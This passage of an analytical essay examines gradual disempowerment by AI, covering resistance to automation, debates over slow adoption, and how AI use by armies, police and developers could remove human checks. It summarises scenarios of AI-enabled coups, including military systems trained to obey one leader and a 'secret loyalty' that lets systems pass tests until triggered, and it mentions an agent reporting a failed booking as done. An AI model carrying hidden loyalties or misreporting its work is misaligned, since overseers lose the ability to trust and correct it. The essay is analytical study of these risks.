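Beliefs have little effect until people organise. Jedlička's main examples of organised resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which crowds attacked threshing machines. He also discusses Marx, whose analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a cause and gave their opponents something to organise against. He imagines a similar division over AI, between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost work or independence to it. Many workers at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

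Countries also differ. Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security to soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to control the use of AI and the public story about it. The United States leaves more to companies. Nagar and Eaves support the general point with an example from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, but its effects depended on each region's institutions. Workers' pay rose and feudalism weakened in the west, while lords capped pay and serfdom grew stronger in the east.

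If AI's effects vary this much, disempowerment is less likely to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A country that had kept people in charge could show others how to recover. But it would have to remain strong enough to refuse to follow its neighbours, and geopolitical rivalry threatens that strength. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge most when capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries. A cautious country would also fall behind fastest under those conditions.

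Jedlička describes psychological mechanisms that could lead people either to defend AI or to resist it. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and others in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such attachments might defend AI. But according to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom try to restore it, so a system that constantly monitors and advises them could provoke a revolt. He does not claim to know which response will prevail.

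Politics can also settle which form of a technology spreads, and this choice may be hard to reverse. Jedlička's example is the Gauge Act of 1846, which ended a conflict over the width of British railway tracks. The Act did not slow the railways down, and much of the other history he cites is similar. Power looms and threshing machines spread despite riots, and he concedes that the riots' direct impact was often short-lived. He links the printing press to the Reformation and the wars that followed, but printing survived them. In many countries, Marxism changed who owned industry and how its gains were distributed, but most of those countries industrialised anyway.

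These cases are better evidence that people change the terms on which a technology spreads than that they stop it. Changing the terms would still matter a great deal, because disempowerment depends on who can question and reverse decisions as well as on how much work machines do. Jedlička presents his cases as aids to thinking about possible futures, not as forecasts. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

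### What unions have won

In spring 2026, school bus drivers in Toronto voted 98% in favour of a strike. Pay was one issue, and another was their employer's move to Samsara, a camera platform that produces automated alerts and driver ratings. The drivers' union, Unifor (2026), announced in May that the new contract did not allow the company to discipline anyone based on these ratings alone, and that someone had to investigate and review the footage first. The contract also forbids storing biometric data that would make facial recognition possible, and drivers can still challenge a decision through the union.

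Even by the union's own account of its success, the company gets its cameras. The drivers secured a small piece of effective human control without slowing the adoption of AI, since a person has to review what happened before the company can penalize a driver over a machine's rating. That protection lasts only as long as the reviewer actually watches the footage.

Nearly 15,000 hospital nurses in New York went on strike in January 2026, and the last group returned after 41 days. Their new contracts raised pay by more than 12% over three years and included the first safeguards for employees against AI, according to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *New York nurses win after 41 days of strike action!*, an article in a British socialist paper sympathetic to the strikers. The nurses were also fighting over staffing levels, violence at work and health benefits, so the strike does not show how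 much they would have given up for the AI safeguards alone. In the 2023 strike that Jedlička cites, the Writers Guild of America also sought rules for the use of AI.

Nurses and bus drivers had leverage because their employers could not operate without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that leverage, so strikes are better evidence of what workers can win now than of what they could win from an employer with more capable AI.

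### The Texas pause on data centres

Resistance reached the state government in Texas. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, was calling the state the epicentre of AI development, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas power grid and to approve no more connections until they had finished. Developers and other large users had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

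The order might not cover about 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A legal note, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), suggested that developers in a hurry consider starting operations without going through the grid's connection process. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. After campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still getting through, the agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper. It resumed normal reviews in November, as Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports, before the audit of the grid queue was finished.

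By then Abbott had lost the election of 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to ban new approvals until the legislature passed protective laws. Even such a ban might leave a lot of construction untouched. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites estimates from the research firm Modo Energy that projects totalling about 25 gigawatts were under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts had permits. A further 90 gigawatts had only been announced or had gone no further than grid studies. Modo's Brandt Vermillion said that if the ban covered only projects without permits, people should worry more about obtaining enough chips. In that case, the supply of chips would limit construction, and the ban would do little to slow it.

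None of this took an AI system away from anyone using one. The order applied to data centres not yet connected, many of which might never have opened, since a place in the queue does not guarantee that a developer will build. Data centres both train new models and run existing ones, so a long halt could eventually slow both development and use. It would slow use if computing became so scarce or expensive that firms postponed their plans to adopt AI. If firms are slow to adopt mainly because they have to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they may not feel the shortage for years.

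Companies can also build data centres elsewhere and serve the same customers. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, mentions Google's $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia while discussing the wider effects of local restrictions. This does not prove that the restrictions caused the expansion. But a Texan insurer can use a model whether it runs in Dallas or abroad, so blocking data centres in a state need not stop companies there from using AI.

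### What voters object to

The politics of data centres changed very quickly, which supports Jedlička's claim that scenarios should not take present attitudes for granted. In an exit poll for NBC, 76% of voters nationwide opposed a new data centre in their community. In October, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centres developers could build in the state. These figures come from CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, in which the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus says data centres connect economic development to everyday concerns such as electricity bills, water and property rights. Most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centres also passed, including 21 in Ohio.

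A voter can dislike a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill and still use AI at work, but opposition to data centres is also partly about AI itself. Most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters tend to oppose data centres nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Gallup asked more directly about pace in September 2025 and found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed the development of AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). This result doesn't show whether the same people would give up a cheaper insurance policy or a faster diagnosis.

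### Whether money bought influence

The midterm elections also tested the idea that economic gains buy political influence. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Despite this spending, much of the country swung strongly to the Democrats.

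The same donors had more success in the party primaries. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that Andreessen and Brockman help to fund, ran advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI safety, and Bores lost. Gold reports that one of the network's first advertisements for a candidate it supported referred to "promoting American technology investment" and did not mention AI directly. The network's backers may have seen little benefit in asking voters to support AI by name.

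Money may work better when fewer people are paying attention, which would explain the difference between the primaries and the general election. But a few races cannot establish this, and the Democrats might have won in November whatever the industry spent. The industry was also divided. Public First, a rival network with ties to the AI company Anthropic, supports stricter rules, and candidates it had backed in primaries also won seats. The tobacco example from Kulveit and colleagues is about decades of steady pressure on policy and opinion. One bad election for the industry's donors does not rule out that kind of influence, but it shows that wealth from AI can provoke opposition as well as buy support.

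### When competition beats resistance

Competition usually forces adoption when customers can switch from a company that refuses to one that doesn't. The Toronto contract binds one bus company. If its rivals could cut costs by disciplining drivers by algorithm, they might offer school boards a lower price and take its work. An industry-wide agreement would remove that advantage, but Critch's company boards could not arrange one. Resistance lasts longer when the same restrictions bind every competitor, or when the work has to be done in a particular place, as nursing does.

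The size of AI's advantage also matters. A firm that keeps people in charge can survive a rival whose costs are 2% lower, especially if its customers value human service. It would probably not survive one that charged half as much. An organisation that can afford to refuse AI today could therefore be unable to afford it once models improve, even if its managers, workers and customers have not changed their minds. This is a reason to doubt that slow adoption now reflects a lasting social choice.

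Resistance also needs a visible target. People can oppose a data centre because it is a large building with an owner, a permit and an effect on the local grid, and a bus driver monitored by a camera can complain to her union. Opponents have no such target when an official starts letting a model draft regulations, or when a bank's managers stop reading the analysis behind its loans. If services improve at the same time, the people affected may see no reason to object. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of handovers like these, which the protests of 2026 barely addressed.

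## The case that adoption is slow because AI still lacks abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits matter most if AI systems can already do far more than institutions let them do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that they can. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. If he is right, slow adoption today offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because it would end soon after models gained those abilities.

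### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning from experience at work. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so it would need a model trained for that task, then another for the next small task. A new technician would learn both from a few corrections.

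Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of unwritten knowledge as a barrier outside the model, but Patel thinks it is a barrier because models can't learn it the way a new employee does.

Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which he argues would be a waste if models could soon learn these skills at work. The spending also fits another explanation, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that Anthropic trains models on many tasks so that they get better at tasks outside the training too, as language models did when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the wider internet.

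Amodei added that a model can read about a million tokens, or fragments of text, at once, which might take a person days or weeks. Programmers rarely complain to him that Anthropic's model lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. He had tried for years to get models to pick the best clips from his transcripts, and they did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job". He still hired people because he could help them improve over time.

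### The hiring analogy

Patel's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Firms hire people all the time, although hiring is costly and employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones.
2. An AI system that could do everything a human office worker does would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what other copies had learned. An employer who wanted more staff could start another copy of a system it had already vetted.
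3. Firms would therefore take on such systems at least as readily as they hire people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.
4. AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that.
5. So current models cannot do everything a human office worker does.

Patel says revenue is four orders of magnitude too low, a factor of 10,000, which looks exaggerated. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue alone at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and 10,000 times that is $100 trillion, about twice Patel's figure for all human wages. A thousandfold gap would still support the fourth step.

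Patel's conclusion follows from his premises, but hardly anyone in this debate disputes it. Amodei agreed that today's models are not at that level. The dispute is about how much of the work that models can already do still goes to people. If models could handle 30% of office work well and firms let them do only 5%, to use invented figures, revenue would be far below what a complete worker would earn, as Patel observes. But the immediate limit would be adoption rather than ability. Patel's argument doesn't show that firms already use everything the models can do.

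The third step is also open to question, because AI systems would still differ from new workers in some ways even if they were more capable. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled and experienced immigrants join an economy immediately and suggests that sufficiently general AI could do the same. But a surgeon who moves abroad may have to requalify before she can operate, even though her skill has not changed.

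One difference between AI and human workers is liability. If an accountant hides a loss, her employer can dismiss her, her profession can expel her and a court can punish her. None of these penalties can be applied to software, so the firm bears the risk unless its supplier agrees to share it. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still be liable for them.

Access to data is another obstacle. A new employee sees files as her work requires them, but the speed Patel describes depends on letting an AI system read everything at once, including salaries, legal disputes and customers' records. A firm might reasonably refuse that access to a newcomer, however capable.

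Trust in people and trust in AI are harder to compare. Employers know from long experience how trained people tend to fail, and different people fail in different ways. Copies of one model share its faults, so a bad model can do damage in every job it is used for on the same day, whereas a bad hire does damage in only one. The ease of copying a vetted system is thus also a reason to vet it for longer.

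The need to redesign work, however, supports Patel's view. Someone who takes over a job can usually do it as her predecessor did. If a model can do only seven of a job's ten parts, the firm has to divide the work differently and check the handoffs between the model and its workers. A model that could do all ten could take over the job without these changes. Some of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades may therefore be needed only because models cannot yet do whole jobs. Firms would still have to redesign work to get larger gains, like those that factories got from giving each machine its own motor.

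Even AI that could fully replace human workers might take a few years to spread. If a firm used AI only to replace people who left, and a fifth of its remaining human staff left each year, AI would hold half the jobs in about three years. Dismissing staff would be quicker but more likely to provoke strikes.

### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei thinks both limits are real. He describes models' abilities as growing on a fast exponential curve, with their spread through the economy on another fast exponential slightly behind. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He doubts that even far more powerful AI would spread instantly, because customers would still have to change how they work.

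Amodei's best evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An individual developer can start using it immediately, and start-ups adopt it many months before a large company that sells food. The large company has to satisfy its lawyers and its security and compliance staff, then justify the cost and plan how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both kinds of company can buy the same product, so a general lack of ability cannot explain the whole delay, although the model may handle a start-up's new code better than an old company's tangled systems. For a product this easy to install, the delay appears to be months rather than decades. But Amodei has a commercial interest in the tool, and a company can adopt it without coming to depend on it.

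Amodei also allows for a delay in his spending plans. He has a hunch that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, but he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or possibly five. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to spending early. He said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion in revenue but earned $800 billion.

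He also said that deployment was being held back because models couldn't yet use a computer reliably. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he thought they still had to become more reliable.

### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and quickly building systems far more capable than people. Later that year, the project responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that the two had looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones would set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, specialists and training to install a sepsis model, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The response cited a study in which 76% of doctors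 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures often combine trivial uses with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys measured different things, so both figures could be correct. But a doctor who checks her own diagnosis with a chatbot still makes the decision herself, and disempowerment depends on people handing decisions over to AI.

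The AI Futures Project also challenged the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the delay may be because AI lacks the ability to learn from so little data. This is a good reply to the claim that learning to drive must be slow, but it doesn't account as well for the time needed to prove that a car is safe. If a human driver has a serious crash once in a million miles, a company needs several million miles of driving to show that its software does better, however quickly the software learned.

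In November 2025 both groups signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build what they need to use it. AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still, at the end of 2029, sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but would not book one to London and report that the task was done.

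They also agreed that strong AGI, if "developed and deployed" within a decade, would not be normal. The word "deployed" assumes that institutions have already adopted the system, so the statement leaves open whether they would. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build such a system in a laboratory alone. As the researcher Ajeya Cotra summarised Narayanan's reasoning in their debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to test agents in real conditions, where they meet failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If he is right, slow adoption is one reason AI still lacks abilities.

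In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) said there was enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some capability threshold. They argued that better models alone would not automate deciding what to build or delivering it, even in a profession with few regulatory barriers. But experience with present models can rule out only thresholds they have already passed. A model that learned a company's priorities over six months would have an ability that Patel thinks today's models lack.

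*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. This contradicts Patel, who infers from weak sales that models are limited. The AI Futures Project denies that uptake is slow. These critics of the normal-technology view agree that AI could transform society, but disagree about whether adoption is slow and why.

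### Reliability

Reliability is an ability, and institutions have good reason to be cautious about models that lack it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this in their own research. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they and their co-authors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

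The two diagnoses of slow adoption are hard to separate because either a better model or a change in the law could lead a firm to hand over the same work. Suppose software saves a firm *s* dollars each time it handles a case alone, and a mistake costs *c* dollars. The firm gains on average if the error rate *p* is below *s*/*c*. A better model lowers *p*, while a change in the law might lower *c*.

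The firm also has to estimate *p*. If software handles *n* typical cases without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The table uses an invented saving of $20 per case.

| Cost of a mistake | Highest error rate worth accepting | Error-free cases needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 14 |
| $1,000 | 2% | About 150 |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

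The firm in the top row can test the software in an afternoon. The firm in the bottom row needs 15,000 cases to test it, even if the software is perfect, and may have to start again when its supplier replaces the model. Firms could shorten the wait by pooling their results if their cases were alike. A lack of ability explains why a firm rejects software that actually makes too many mistakes. Once the software is good enough, the remaining delay is the time needed to prove it, which is longest where mistakes do the most harm.

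People can also easily overestimate how much AI ability goes unused. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, notes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the educator Sal Khan reported being told that AI agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of a call centre's staff. Newport wants people to respond to what AI does now rather than to such claims. If the agents can't handle those calls, managers who keep their staff aren't being slow to adopt AI.

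### What should happen after a large jump in capability

If a new model could learn a job over several months and do it as reliably as an experienced employee, Patel's view implies that firms would quickly put it to work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to be gradual however fast capabilities improve, so they say a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their views. They think crossing capability thresholds is necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and accept that it would test their theory much more severely. The table shows what each diagnosis implies.

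| What to watch | If missing abilities were the limit | If adoption is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms' use in the following year | It rises sharply in jobs the old model could not do | It grows at about the same pace as before |
| Firms that keep their old procedures | They soon hand over whole jobs | They gain little until they reorganise |
| Use if models then stop improving | It soon levels off | It keeps growing for years |

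Amodei's position implies something in between, with start-ups moving first, large firms following months later and revenue growing several times over each year.

A shortage of computing power could make the test misleading. If every firm wanted the new model at once, suppliers might not be able to serve them all, and use would grow slowly even though the model was capable and firms were willing to use it. High prices and waiting lists would be signs of a shortage, while idle capacity would suggest that the cause lay with the firms.

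The larger problem is that either side could explain away evidence against its view. Patel expects to conclude in 2030 that AI has improved greatly but still needs "X, Y, and Z" before it can earn trillions. He may be right, but if every disappointing year reveals another missing ability, sales figures can never count against his view. Narayanan and Kapoor could likewise dismiss any surge in users by saying that people are trying a product without changing how they work.

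According to a comment under *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be evidence against his claim that agents need long experience of real use before they work well.

A fairer test would measure a model's ability before looking at its sales. Researchers could place the model in a few cooperative firms, give it the access a new employee gets, and compare its work with that of new employees over six months. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, to identify when agents cross the thresholds that matter in different fields. If a model passed the six-month trial and ordinary firms gave it whole jobs within about a year, Patel's diagnosis would look right. If firms were still giving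 it only parts of jobs five years later, with computing cheap and plentiful, missing abilities could not explain the slow adoption.

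## The case that adoption by a few institutions would be enough

If a country's army, treasury and largest AI developer handed most of their decisions to AI, its citizens could lose a great deal of influence while its shops, schools and clinics carried on as before. Patel draws his conclusions from the total revenue of AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw theirs from how whole industries change. Both arguments are about the typical employer, so they may not account for this kind of loss. A survey that gave every organisation equal weight would barely show it.

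### What makes an institution pivotal

A *pivotal institution* is one of the few organisations whose decisions shape what many others do. It need not be large. A central bank may employ far fewer people than a supermarket chain, but when it raises interest rates, borrowers across the country pay more.

Armies and police are pivotal because they can use force. Treasuries, central banks and the biggest investors are pivotal because they control money, and legislatures, courts and regulators because they make rules that others have to follow. These kinds of influence overlap, and force can settle questions that seem unrelated to it. Jedlička mentions that American railways had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard.

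An institution can also be pivotal because it controls the AI systems that others use. If 10,000 firms rely on one developer's model, a change in how the developer trains it can reach all of them in the next update, without any of them deciding on it. Jedlička calls such early choices "foundational imprints", since they can leave lasting traces in later models. One of his examples is the refusal of some Chinese models to discuss politically sensitive subjects, which fits China's rules on content. Unlike an army's influence, this kind depends on diffusion. Unless a developer can do something powerful with its models itself, it has little influence over other organisations until they rely on those models.

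Pivotal institutions may also be less constrained by what AI can't yet do. An army can pay for the research it needs, while a bakery has to wait until somebody sells a suitable product. The historian Alex Roland describes technology as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. Jedlička adds that those who want to walk through may hire others to open it. The internet, for example, began largely as an American defence project. An institution with that much money can do something about both missing abilities and slow adoption.

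### Wages and taxes

The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe require very different amounts of AI adoption. Wages lose their importance only if most employers stop needing people. If one bank replaces its clerks, the clerks can look for work elsewhere. If a tenth of all employers replaced their entire staff, pay would probably fall, but the other nine tenths would still depend on human labour.

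Taxes matter because governments that depend on them have had to respond to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' work, money and military service. A government that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights.

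Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Beblawi and Luciani (1987), write that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can spend its income on keeping the loyalty of those best placed to remove it, such as the social elite and the army. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effects.

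Oil can free a government from depending on its taxpayers while the rest of the economy hardly changes. AI could do this less easily, because an AI company earns money only if customers pay for its systems, and profits large enough to fund a government would require a great many customers. Those customers could live abroad, so a small country with a successful developer could fund its government from foreign sales while its own offices hardly used AI. A large country would normally lose its tax base to AI only if AI had spread through much of its economy.

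### The power to refuse an order

The human check on force is easier to lose. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that this limits governments in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the population its soldiers and police come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units.

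Suppose a government sends 5,000 police officers to clear protesters from a square, and 2,000 refuse to go. The protest may well continue. But if the government has replaced most of the force with drones run by 20 operators, it needs only those 20 to cooperate. Even if no other employer in the country used AI, one ministry could bring this about through a series of purchases, each defended as a way to save money or keep officers safe.

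Officials provide a similar check because they use judgment when they apply laws. A benefits officer, for example, may decide not to cut off a family over a missing form. Software could apply the rule in every case within hours of a minister changing it. Removing this check, too, requires changes in a few departments rather than throughout the economy.

| What people would lose | How widely AI would have to spread |
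|---|---|
| Their importance as workers | Most employers in most industries |
| Their importance as taxpayers | Much of the economy, or the customers of a developer that sells abroad |
| The ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders | The armed forces and police |
| The judgment of officials | The main ministries and agencies |
| Independent sources of advice | Many users, but only a few developers |

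The last row mixes the two patterns. Many people would have to rely on AI advice, but a handful of developers would decide what that advice was like.

### Coups without soldiers

*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, examines how a small group could deliberately exploit these changes. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade AI systems that followed their instructions.

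The article describes three ways to carry out a coup with military AI. Developers might train the systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. Somebody might build in a secret loyalty, so that the systems passed their tests and behaved normally until that person needed them. Or a company or country with a large advantage in hacking might take control of many systems at once. The force might not have to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and it reports no actual case of a secret loyalty, though it expects them to become possible as AI advances.

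These scenarios involve people who want power, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require. A coup is also a decisive event, so it falls outside the definition of slow failure. The two are still closely connected because both become possible once institutions have replaced the people who could refuse. That replacement may take years and look harmless throughout. A ruler who took power this way would also have few people left to check the AI systems, so control could later pass to those systems.

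The same article includes a fictional scenario in which company executives gain power without a coup. The US government brings all AI development under a council on which the leading company, Apex, holds three of nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize control openly but have no reason to.

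The story shows how a minority on one committee could steer a country by controlling the advice that everyone else receives. But it is only partly an example of narrow adoption, because the council's power also depends on an economy that AI has already changed. By 2032 in the story, AI companies pay most federal taxes and AI has replaced many workers.

### Weighting adoption by influence

A simple formula shows how far average adoption can mislead:

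D = Σ (w × a × q)

For each institution, *w* is its share of all institutional influence, so the values of *w* add up to 1. The share of its decisions made by AI is *a*, and the share of those AI decisions that people can't effectively control is *q*. Multiplying the three for each institution and adding up the results gives D, the share of total influence that AI exercises without effective human control.

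Imagine a society with 1,000 institutions. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real country.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Who has influence | All 1,000 equally | Ten institutions hold 40%, the other 990 hold 60% |
| Decisions made by AI (*a*) | 10% everywhere | 60% at the ten, 2% at the rest |
| Of those, without effective human control (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
| Average adoption, counting each institution once | 10% | 2.6% |
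| D | 5% | 12.6% |

In Case A, D is 10% of 50%, or 5%. In Case B, the ten pivotal institutions contribute 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 12%, and the other 990 contribute 0.60 × 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.6%, for a total of 12.6%. Adoption measured by a survey would be about a quarter as high in Case B as in Case A, but people would have lost two and a half times as much influence.

The formula also shows that, in Case B, restoring control in the ten pivotal institutions would lower D more than keeping AI out of hundreds of ordinary ones. If the 990 ordinary institutions doubled their use of AI, D would rise only from 12.6% to 13.2%. If the ten pivotal ones kept using AI just as much but reduced *q* from 50% to 10%, D would fall to 3%, which is lower than in Case A.

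The result depends heavily on the weights. With the other figures unchanged, the ten institutions would have to hold about 14% of all influence for Case B to be as bad as Case A. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. If income were the only source of influence, ten companies could hold at most 10% of it, and D would be no more than 3.9%. Case B can therefore be as bad as Case A only if force, rule-making or control over AI systems counts for much more than income. This is plausible for an army within its own country, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

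Some decisions also matter more than others, so *a* should give them more weight. An army could let AI make 99% of its decisions, nearly all of them about spare parts, while people still decided when to open fire. Kulveit and colleagues propose one measure that accounts for this in companies, the share of *major* corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Estimating *q* is harder, because an institution may report that a person reviews every case even if the reviewers miss most errors. Researchers could insert deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers caught and managed to reverse.

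D also leaves out the danger of a coup. If one general had complete control of an automated army, *q* would be zero and so would the army's contribution to D, even though nearly everyone else would have lost their influence over the army. To include that case, *q* would have to measure whether an institution's AI decisions are accountable to the people it is supposed to serve, not just to some human.

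### Are pivotal institutions too cautious?

Pivotal institutions usually have to follow more rules than ordinary businesses do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, in large part because of regulation. When the aviation industry began to use AI, regulators applied existing safety standards to the technology. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules made it easier to halt trading.

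If they are right, average adoption could exaggerate the danger. Suppose the ten institutions with 40% of the influence let AI make 2% of their decisions, while the other 990 let it make 10%. Average adoption would be 9.9%, almost the same as in Case A, but D would be only 3.4%.

However, a government can change the rules for its own army, which an airline can't do with aircraft safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but they note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons and not nuclear power stations, because a badly run power station mostly harms the country that built it. The same reasoning suggests that governments have more cause to hurry with AI weapons than with AI in hospitals. 80,000 Hours hopes that armies will be careful but fears that rivalry or war could lead them to deploy systems too early.

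Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power. They consider that a company could become so powerful that a failure of its AI "might take down civilization with it", and they regard such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents. They propose spreading power out, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. In the formula, this lowers the largest values of *w* but raises *a* at many more institutions, so D could fall or rise. If all 1,000 institutions in Case B had equal influence, *q* stayed at 50%, and the 990 ordinary institutions let AI make 10% of their decisions, D would fall to about 5%. If they let it make 30%, D would rise to about 15%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion as automatically safe.

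### Do they still need everyone else?

An automated army would still need fuel, spare parts, electricity and chips. As long as people produce these things, a government that turned on its population might lack the parts to keep its drones flying. Critch's production web would end this dependence, but only after much of the economy had been automated.

A government can sometimes avoid depending on its own citizens by buying goods abroad. Rentier states import much of what they need from people who have no say in how those states are governed, and a state could import its drones in the same way. Its dependence on foreign suppliers might restrain it in a war, but those suppliers have no particular reason to protect its citizens' rights.

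People who are still needed at work can also strike. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if *all* economic and military activity were automated, which implies that people keep some leverage until then. But a strike is safer when the police sent to end it have relatives among the strikers and may refuse. If machines replaced those police, workers could lose some of their leverage long before machines replaced them too. It is hard to say how much they would lose, because past governments that forced people to work always relied on human guards.

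People might also have leverage and see no reason to use it. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This is only a scenario, but in it the oligarchs would not need to break strikes to keep control.

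### From one institution to a whole society

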